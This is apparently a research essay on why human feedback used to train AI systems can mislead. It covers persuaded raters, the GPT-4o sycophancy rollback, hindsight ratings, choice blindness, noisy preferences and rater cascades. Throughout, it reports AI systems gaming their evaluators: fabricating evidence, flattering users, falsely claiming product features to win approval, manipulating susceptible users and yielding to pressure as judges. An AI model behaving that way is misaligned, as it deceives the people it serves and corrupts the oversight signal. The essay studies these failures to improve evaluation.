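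In the original paper, the task-specific reward model may not have had access to the passage. The paper's summary of the training data lists only the question, the options, the answer and the argument as its inputs. Without the passage, the reward model couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so it could only reward whichever sounded better. If the summary is complete, the language model learned to fabricate evidence under conditions that a careful developer would avoid.

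The criticism is about how the models became misleading, so the ratings still show that a model can change in ways that make attentive people accept more of its mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, and the rises of 6 to 14 points shouldn't be taken as typical. Some later work has relied on the study without testing it. The theoretical paper *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, uses it as a real-world demonstration that a slightly wrong reward can push a model into a different and more harmful style.

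### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial product provides evidence independent of this experiment. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that exploits evaluators' quirks to look better without improving its answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

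According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

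OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up is less informative because users sometimes prefer an agreeable response. The persuaded rater's approvals of programs are similarly less informative.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also added more recent data and changed how the model used memories of past conversations, and OpenAI's accounts include no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

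The reasons testing missed the problem are clearer. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests checked for sycophancy, and the results of its standard tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who received the new model seemed to like it. The A/B test could not have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged. OpenAI had used one kind of judgement as both a training signal and an oversight signal, so both had the same fault.

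Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They had talked to it at length and judged it against OpenAI's written standards for model behaviour, so they reached their verdict by a different route from the users. OpenAI weighed the vague unease of a few testers against good ratings from many more users, and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such concerns, even when A/B tests look good. If OpenAI had asked what each group based its verdict on, it would have had a reason to give the testers more weight.

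Average ratings may hide a problem even when most users judge well. Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, only a few of whom were easy to influence. The models learned to manipulate those few and behaved normally with the others. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

Approval can reward habits other than flattery. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that training on approval makes models indifferent to the truth, which also leads to empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that are true but misleading.

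### Would it have worked for the false answer?

Sound arguments also persuade people, so persuasion is not bad in itself. A rater who reverses her verdict after following a proof has good reason to do so. If developers discarded every verdict that a system's explanation had influenced, they would lose the ones where the explanation helped the rater see something true.

A better test is whether the same means of persuasion would have worked as well for a false answer. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to the argument:

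LR = P(rater approves | system argues for the true answer) / P(rater approves | system argues for a false answer)

A reviewer's approval is good evidence that an answer is correct if she is much more likely to approve correct answers than incorrect ones, even when the system persuaded her. If she is equally likely to approve either, her approval is no evidence of correctness, however strongly she feels about it.

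Recent experiments suggest that some very effective persuasion does badly on this test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 19,000 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, after hours of preparation and with cash prizes on offer. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking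 to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

The AI system's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also hardly noticed inaccuracy, since the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

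The finding about accuracy is a correlation, and a policy proposal isn't true or false in the way an answer about a passage is. Raters with time to look things up may also do better. Still, the finding suggests that when people can't check claims, many false claims may persuade them about as well as many true ones.

| What changed the rater's mind | Would it have worked as well for the false answer? | What her approval shows |
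|---|---|---|
| She multiplied 83 by 97 and got 8,051, so it isn't prime | No, since a prime number has no such factors | The answer is almost certainly right |
| The program passed her own simple tests | Less well at first, but better once training rewards passing simple tests | Fairly good evidence that gets weaker |
| The system made dozens of claims that she couldn't check | About as well, judging by Hackenburg and colleagues | Very little |
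| The system flattered her | Just as well | Nothing about correctness |

As the second row shows, the answer can change during training. A confident tone is useful evidence as long as a system uses it only when it has good grounds, but if developers reward the system for approval, it can learn to sound confident every time. The test therefore has to consider false answers that the system could learn to defend, as well as those it defends badly now.

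The value of approval as a signal also depends on the rater. A valid proof may convince both a mathematician, who would have noticed a false step, and someone impressed by the symbols, who probably wouldn't have.

Developers can measure the ratio on questions with known answers by making the system argue for the right answer half the time, as the consultancy experiments did. The result may be too optimistic, because a system told to defend a false answer may do it less skilfully than one that has learned in training to mislead. Wen and colleagues found a related difference when they tried to detect errors from a model's internal activity. Their detector worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs on cue, but did little better than guessing on the model that RLHF had changed.

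Many questions, such as how much of one's life to give to work, have no false answer to use as a comparison. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) uses a different standard for these cases, defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions and leads them away from rational thinking. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain who wanted everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that was bad for the user, such as making a lonely person depend on it. In others its hidden aim was good for the user, such as encouraging independence, or it had none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

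Existing methods for detecting manipulation were almost no help in identifying whose beliefs had changed most. A persuasiveness score had a correlation of 0.137 with the size of the change, and a check for manipulative strategies had almost none. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but they systematically underestimated the change. A developer therefore can't rely on these detection methods to find approvals that manipulation produced. The detectors may still be right about which messages are manipulative, since a manipulative message can fail to persuade and an honest one can succeed.

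### Ratings collected after the consequences

If developers can't easily filter out approvals gained by persuasion, they could instead ask for ratings later. A customer may like a chatbot's advice about which television to buy, then change their mind once the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose *hindsight feedback*, in which evaluators see the results of the advice before they rate it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they use a language model to simulate them.

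Their argument compares two ways of valuing the same conversation. If s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is how well things turn out for the customer in that state, then

immediate rating = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight rating = Σ P(s) · U(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to s after talking to the chatbot, and P(s) is the probability the simulator assigns to it. The customer's immediate rating has the same form as the rating from the evaluator who saw only part of what the robot did, except that what the customer can't see lies in the future, and the chatbot's words help form her beliefs about it. The simulator doesn't use those words to determine what the products are like. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, as any adviser does, but it can't improve its rating by misdescribing the item. This holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long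 as the chatbot's words don't cause them.

In the main experiment, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the full specifications of three products. The customer's utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet the requirement. If she buys something suitable, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so it is at most 1.

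Suppose that none of the televisions has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims that the cheapest one does and leaves the customer 90% sure of it. She expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while an honest answer would have left her with 0. The lie therefore gets a higher immediate rating than the honest answer would, but a lower one in hindsight, when its utility turns out to be −1.

The trained chatbots behaved much as this predicts. When Liang and colleagues trained one on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, and the chatbot began to falsely claim that products had features customers wanted. With hindsight ratings, both measures rose. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses showed a similar pattern. A language model supplied all the ratings used in training, so these results show what happens with an artificial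 evaluator that is easy to mislead in this way.

The researchers then tested two finished shopping chatbots on 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Right after the conversation, participants rated the first 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second. Regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, were 64% and 23%.

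An A/B test that used only immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good, just as OpenAI's test failed to reveal the fault in its update. People's immediate ratings of the second chatbot rose and fell with the true utility, but their ratings of the first showed no detectable relationship with it. The same rating from the same kind of customer was informative only about the second chatbot, because immediate ratings had trained only the first to create false expectations.

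A chatbot can still be rewarded for misleading people who judge it in hindsight. In the human study, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but people who bought nothing got no further information. A chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would not have been caught, and one that hid a cheaper, equally suitable product might not have been either. Liang and colleagues call such limited information *partial hindsight*, and in their simulations it produced worse alignment than giving evaluators all the relevant facts.

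The method also needs consequences that someone can observe or simulate. A television's resolution is easy to check, but a simulator can't show how a plan for making a more advanced AI system safe will turn out unless much of what the evaluators are trying to judge is already built into it. The simulator must also stay independent of the chatbot, because if it used the sales conversation as evidence about the product, the lie would affect both ratings. Liang and colleagues recognise that longer and more complicated chains of consequences would need more adaptive simulation.

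Some evidence suggests that the benefits extend beyond shopping. On a set of tests for false statements, the chatbot trained with hindsight scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings. On a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, it scored 0.667, slightly better than the original model's 0.685.

Hindsight is useful because it gives raters new evidence about what happened. Waiting before asking for a rating is easier, but it doesn't guarantee that evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a delay would weaken the influence of a persuasive conversation. But people may forget sound arguments too, and a customer who never finds out what she bought can't correct her rating however long she waits.

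### What feedback logs can reveal

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that, for one simple kind of error, a developer cannot work out which users were misled from existing ratings, even millions of them. In their setup, a simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own fixed success rate, and gradually learns which is best. A biased user misperceives some of the results. An observer sees every choice, but not the results or how the user perceived them.

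Let μ be an option's true success rate, u the chance that a success looks like a success to the user, and v the chance that a failure looks like one. The user then experiences a success rate of

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose two options succeed 60% and 30% of the time, and a user recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. To this user, the options seem to succeed 80% and 65% of the time. A user with accurate perception, choosing between options that really do succeed 80% and 65% of the time, would make each choice with the same probability. The observer therefore can't tell the two users apart, however long the log is. Classifiers trained on simulated logs were 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

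A log full of approvals is ambiguous in the same way, because it could come from a good system or from raters who miss half of its failures. But the proof covers only errors that occur at a fixed rate. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal *confirmation bias*, in which people discount a bad result more heavily the more they expected a good one. The impossibility result also no longer holds if the observer has independent information about the results, which hindsight feedback supplies.

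Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect strong confirmation bias by making an option suddenly start to fail every time. An unbiased user soon abandons the option, while a user with a strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two types clearly. The researchers don't recommend doing this to real users, who would probably give up first, and they say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

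A developer could test paid raters who have agreed to it by mixing questions with known answers into their work, including some wrong answers with good explanations. The share of these wrong answers that a rater approves directly estimates how often persuasion works for a false answer. The developer would have to keep replacing the examples with ones from the latest version of the system, since a rater who resists an older version's explanations may still be persuaded by a newer version's. This method wouldn't work for tasks that nobody can check, because they have no known answers.

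Recording more than the verdict also helps. Wen and colleagues asked their raters to explain each decision and kept the tests that the programming students wrote. These records showed that incorrect programs had passed the students' tests, and which kinds of input those tests had missed. A log of verdicts alone would have shown only a 14-point rise in approval.

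## Preferences formed while answering the question

A rater can explain to a developer how she reached a decision only if she knows that herself. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed one, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. People are better at noticing such changes when they already hold a view. In later experiments that reversed their answers to moral and political statements, they noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

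### Swapped answers in preference labelling

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when a response they rejected is presented as their choice, using the kind of comparisons that RLHF uses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

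One pair of responses answered the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The screen then showed the other, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Only 21% of the explanations drew on the rejected response in this way. Another 34.5% matched the response the person had actually chosen, although the person didn't object to the swap, and 35.5% were too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). So we can't conclude that people had no preference in 91% of cases. Some apparently remembered what they had liked. Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

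The swap came after the choice, so an ordinary labelling platform would have recorded the original answer correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence against trusting the explanations than against trusting the labels. A separate reason to doubt the labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. Each chose a response and explained why, and the experimenter then calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Unlike the human participants, the models could still see their earlier answers. When the earlier answer was a label with no reasoning, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every error. Open pressure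 worked much better. When the experimenter said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

Wu tested how unreliable labels affect reward models by randomly reversing some of the labels in the dataset and training two small models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses in the smaller model, while halving it in the larger model took 33%. The usual measure, how often the preferred response scores higher, fell much less. In the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

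The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. If raters prefer response A to response B 88% of the time, A's reward is 2 higher. If someone reverses 16% of the labels at random, the labels favor A about 76% of the time and the gap falls to about 1.1. A still scores higher, so checking only the order would not reveal the errors. The same noise can change the order of pairs whose rewards were already close. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about a fifth of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

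Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing them on the clearest 30%. Wu considers reversing the closest pairs the more realistic test, because weak preferences are the easiest to influence. But the experiment reversed every label in the group, whereas a rater with no preference would still pick the better response half the time by chance.

### Whether there was a preference to measure

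In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic described a less extreme possibility, the *constructed preference*, in which a person cares about several relevant things but weighs them only when asked. The answer then depends on which of them the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

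Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out what kind of answers raters have given before deciding how to combine them. If two raters disagree because they have different values, a developer might take a majority vote or train a separate reward model for each group. If neither rater has a view, both methods would turn chance answers into a policy. The paper divides answers into four types and suggests a way to handle each.

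| What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | Answers to an identical question vary widely | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| A preference constructed on the spot | Answers change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| A fault in the task, or a careless reading | Ratings that make no sense for the content | Fix the task or screen the raters |
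| A real preference | Answers stay stable over time and across wordings | Train on it |

To tell whether raters already held a preference or formed it while answering, developers could repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, and ask several questions about the same value. These checks can miss differences in how raters interpret a question. If one rater thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means comforting, both could answer consistently, and a developer would have to ask them what they took the word to mean.

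Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. One person rated the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. But when the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

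Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency does not just average out. But that difference could partly be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter may therefore favour strict raters over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

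### The same step, praised or punished

A rater may also have good reason to give the same behaviour two different ratings. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. For two rounds the dog behaved accordingly, walking through the green squares, taking a safe detour, or taking the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

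The dog's first step in that last round was identical for everyone. Trainers whose dog had previously been bad gave it an average of 9.8, those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. Unlike the evaluators who thought they saw a robot grasp a ball, these trainers were right about what they saw, but they judged the step against what the dog had done before.

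MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback measures an action's *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the value of what the learner usually does in that situation. If the bad route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10, trainers should respond to the detour with 6 for a bad dog, −4 for a good dog and 0 for an alright dog, whose behavior hasn't changed. The experiment supports the first two predictions but not the third, because people punished the dog that kept taking the detour. They may have wanted it to improve, or may have been comparing the detour with the best route.

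A developer who treated these ratings as noise and averaged them would conclude that the detour was slightly bad, and would miss that it is better than crossing the green squares. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a training method that treats feedback as a comment on the learner's current behaviour, and used it to teach a small robot five behaviours. Their result also complicates the test of asking the same question twice, because a rater who has seen the system improve in the meantime may give the same answer a lower rating if her standards have risen.

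### Too little attention, or still learning

When raters split almost evenly between two responses, the obvious explanation is that the responses are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one may be much better in a way that few raters notice, for instance because the other contains a subtle error. Xing replaces the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with

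ℓ = η + β · Δ

where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would see after thinking it through, β is how much attention she gives the comparison, and η is any automatic pull, such as towards the first response on the screen. With no such pull, an even split can come from a small Δ or a small β, and the labels alone can't show which.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. B's advantage over C is obvious, so 73% of raters choose B. A's strengths are hard to spot, so only 55% choose A over B, and 55% choose A over C. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives C a reward of 0, A about 0.52 and B about 0.63. It ranks B above A because B's advantage over C was easier to see than A's advantage over either.

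Collecting more labels of the same kind would not correct this ranking. Xing shows that, even for a single pair, halving the raters' attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to tell which response is better. Giving raters more time or better tools may therefore help more than hiring more of them. Recording how long they take could also help. In one experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about the angles of bars, taking an average of 2.2 seconds when the options were equal and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. When raters split evenly, slow answers might therefore indicate a real tie, while quick answers might indicate a difference that nobody saw, although judging angles is very different from judging essays.

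Some evaluators are still discovering what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before realising that she prefers thrillers. An observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed each film. If the observer knows only that her choices improve until the average loss from bad ones disappears, the observer can find her favourite by copying her latest choice, but generally can't work out how much she likes the other genres. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices don't show whether she finds comedies nearly as good or can't stand them.

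The theory implies that a person's later choices deserve more weight than her earlier ones, but it assumes that she experiences the results of her choices. A paid rater who never learns whether the answer she approved was correct may not improve at all.

### Labels given after a suggestion

Raters who form an answer on the spot should be especially easy to influence with a suggestion, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, workers read quotes from conversations about health and COVID-19 vaccination and decided which of 20 themes each quote expressed. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

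The workers who didn't see GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the themes it suggested. Those who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them, and followed the suggestions even when the screen said they came from an AI. Seeing the suggestions didn't make workers any faster, but they felt more confident. The unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while one group that saw suggestions applied it to 19.

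Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly applied themes and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. The task has no definitive answers, so people may sometimes have noticed a theme they had overlooked because GPT-4 suggested it. But a developer who used the influenced labels to evaluate GPT-4 would be measuring its influence along with its accuracy.

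People also accept suggestions that are plainly wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any figure they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect.

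There is some evidence on the other side. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that AI suggestions reduced the time most of its 18 annotators needed to divide videos into segments, by a median of 35%. The annotators' labels also became more alike, which the paper attributes to clearer boundaries between segments rather than a change in meaning. That explanation is plausible for marking where an event starts, but less so for deciding what someone's remark expresses.

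In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a paper on identifying speakers' attributes from text, annotators recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's label. Their first answer is therefore not influenced by the model, and the label can still help afterwards, since in several cases the model found something the annotators had missed.

### Noise, or the only preference there is

If a rater chooses response A today and B next week, the conventional explanation is that she has a settled preference and made a mistake on one of those days. Slovic's work suggests that she may have had no preference until she was asked, in which case neither answer is a mistake. It is also possible that she has no view at all. A developer would have reason to respond differently in each case.

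| | Ask again | Record her reasons | Discard her label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a settled preference and sometimes slips | Yes, because averaging removes the slips | Rarely worth the cost | No, since even noisy labels help |
| She forms a preference as she answers | Yes, but vary the wording and order to see what changes her answer | Yes, to learn what she was weighing | Only if the answer depends on something irrelevant |
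| She has no view | Only to find this out | No, because asking invites her to invent some | Yes |

Defenders of the conventional view can accept that answers vary with the setting. They can say that a rater who prefers A in 75% of settings weakly prefers A, and train on that. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable for constructed preferences. They object when there is no preference to find, or when the variation depends on something the system shouldn't learn, such as the order of the options.

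Almost every preference in RLHF is in some sense formed while answering, because the rater has never seen the two responses before. This isn't a fault in itself, since a reviewer who runs a program to judge it also forms her opinion while answering, and it is a good opinion. It matters more whether the rater's answer depends on the responses or on incidental features of the question. If she would have chosen the other response had it appeared on the left, her answer provides little information about either response.

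Matters of value are harder because even the relevant considerations can conflict. One rater in Ghafouri and colleagues' data saw the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" twice and rated it 87 and 54. The reply is balanced but evasive, and each rating may reflect whichever quality she was thinking about at the time. The average is 70.5, which she may never have thought was right. A developer could instead ask her to consider both qualities before rating. That would probably make her answer more stable, but the developer's choice of considerations would help shape it. If developers want her judgement because she has the authority to decide, and not because she is good at detecting some fact, they need to justify their choice of considerations to her as well as to themselves.

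When a developer asks the same question again, the first answer may also change the second. Johansson and colleagues later found that people who were given a face they hadn't chosen carried the altered preference into later choices. So two matching answers don't prove that the preference existed before the first question. A developer can reduce this effect by leaving a long gap between the two questions. Since repeats are expensive, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting by repeating a small subset of questions.

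### Reasons that may be invented

The strongest case for recording reasons is that people can make the same choice for many different ones. If a robot's trainer always prefers that it pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one, the reward model can't learn from these choices whether size or colour matters. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) attach a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method divides the reward model's internal representation of the robot's behaviour into a part that aligns with the words of the reason and a part that doesn't. Training then pushes the first part to explain the preference and the second to score the two behaviours alike.

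In one simulated test, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. A standard reward model trained on two tasks identified the preferred behaviour in 60% of comparisons on the picking task. Adding reasons to the comparisons raised accuracy to 82%, or to 78% when only a quarter of them had a reason. In a larger test, however, the same version of the method did slightly worse than the standard model on one of four tasks.

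Software generated these reasons from the rule that had produced the preferences, so they were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on reliable reasons, and people don't necessarily supply them. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and people cited nonexistent differences between the stockings. A reward model trained on such reasons might learn to reward a quality that had nothing to do with the choice.

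A developer can easily catch some invented reasons by checking whether the stated quality differs between the two responses. This check would rule out any supposed difference between identical stockings, and the participant who called the reply about Lucifer accurate would fail a similar one. Wu also recommends that raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose, so that they can't adapt the criteria to fit the choice, although the swap experiment didn't test this.

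Other reasons will pass these checks without having influenced the rater. A developer can still test whether those reasons predict her later choices. If she says she preferred a response because it cited its sources, she should usually prefer the one with sources in a new pair that is otherwise similar. A reason that passes this test is useful for training even if it didn't cause her original choice, because it describes what she will approve later. The developer should preferably wait before running the test, since giving the reason may affect what she chooses next.

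## Agreement among raters who share a source

A developer who doubts one rater's verdict can ask more raters and take the majority view. Suppose three raters judge a program that is equally likely to be correct or wrong, and each rater is right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. All three are wrong only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so a unanimous verdict is right 92.7% of the time (34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7)).

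If the second and third raters copied the first, the log still shows three matching verdicts, but the chance that they are right remains 70%.

### How sensible people end up copying

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that people who use all their evidence sensibly can still end up copying others. Economists call this an *information cascade*. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn. Suppose they are reviewing the program. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time, and can see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

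Ann follows her own evidence, so Bob can infer it from her verdict. If his evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both approve the program. Carol knows that Ann's evidence favoured it and that Bob's probably did too, so before considering her own evidence she should think the program 75% likely to be correct. Contrary evidence of her own would lower this only to 57%, so she approves either way, and nobody can infer her evidence from her approval. Every later rater is in the same position as Carol, so a hundred approvals provide no more evidence than the first two.

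If Ann and Bob disagree, their evidence cancels out and Carol starts afresh, as Ann did. Sooner or later two verdicts in a row will match and start a cascade. If p is the accuracy of each person's evidence, the chance that the cascade settles on the right verdict is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

With p = 0.7 this is 75.3%, so an endless line of raters who see each other's verdicts does slightly worse than three who vote independently. If they also saw each other's evidence, they would eventually be almost certain to get it right.

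A slightly better first rater can make the whole line less accurate. If Ann were right 71% of the time, Bob and everyone after him would follow her even against their own evidence, so the line would also be right 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which reduced this kind of influence. If Bob always followed his own evidence instead of tossing a coin, he would help the raters after him, and the line would be right about 81% of the time.

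Cascades also depend on people having few options or gaining only from an exact answer. If raters gave a probability instead of approving or rejecting, and scored higher the closer they came to the truth, each answer would shift a little with the rater's own evidence, and later raters could recover that evidence. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any number between 0 and 1 but gain only from an exact match, so they copy an earlier person's answer instead of adjusting it slightly.

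Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. The first urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the second held the reverse. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Participants each saw one ball from it, then took turns guessing aloud which urn it was, and earned money if they were right. A ball pointed to the right urn two times out of three. If the first two people announced the same urn and each had followed their own ball, a third person whose ball suggested the other urn should still have thought the announced urn 67% likely. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where following the earlier guesses was the rational choice.

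People may not reason as cascade models assume. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than rational updating did. Raters who follow this rule may make worse decisions for themselves, but their verdicts are more useful to a developer because each one still reflects separate evidence.

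### Independent raters with a common source

Hiding raters' verdicts from one another prevents cascades, but it doesn't make the verdicts independent. *Jury theorems* are mathematical results about when a group's vote is likely to be right. The first, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, shows that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

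The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, explains why even a secret ballot doesn't meet Condorcet's independence condition. Voters may have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. If one of these common causes misleads one voter, it has probably misled others too. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four kinds of independence and argue that the right one depends on how people interact and form their opinions, including what evidence they all perceive.

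Suppose raters work alone but from the same written guidelines. The guidelines are sound on three-quarters of the questions, where each rater is right 90% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each rater is right only 10% of the time. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall, as in the first example, but a majority of three is right only 73.6% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 75%. The encyclopedia entry shows that, in general, the majority in a very large group of this kind is right about as often as the facts its members share point towards the truth.

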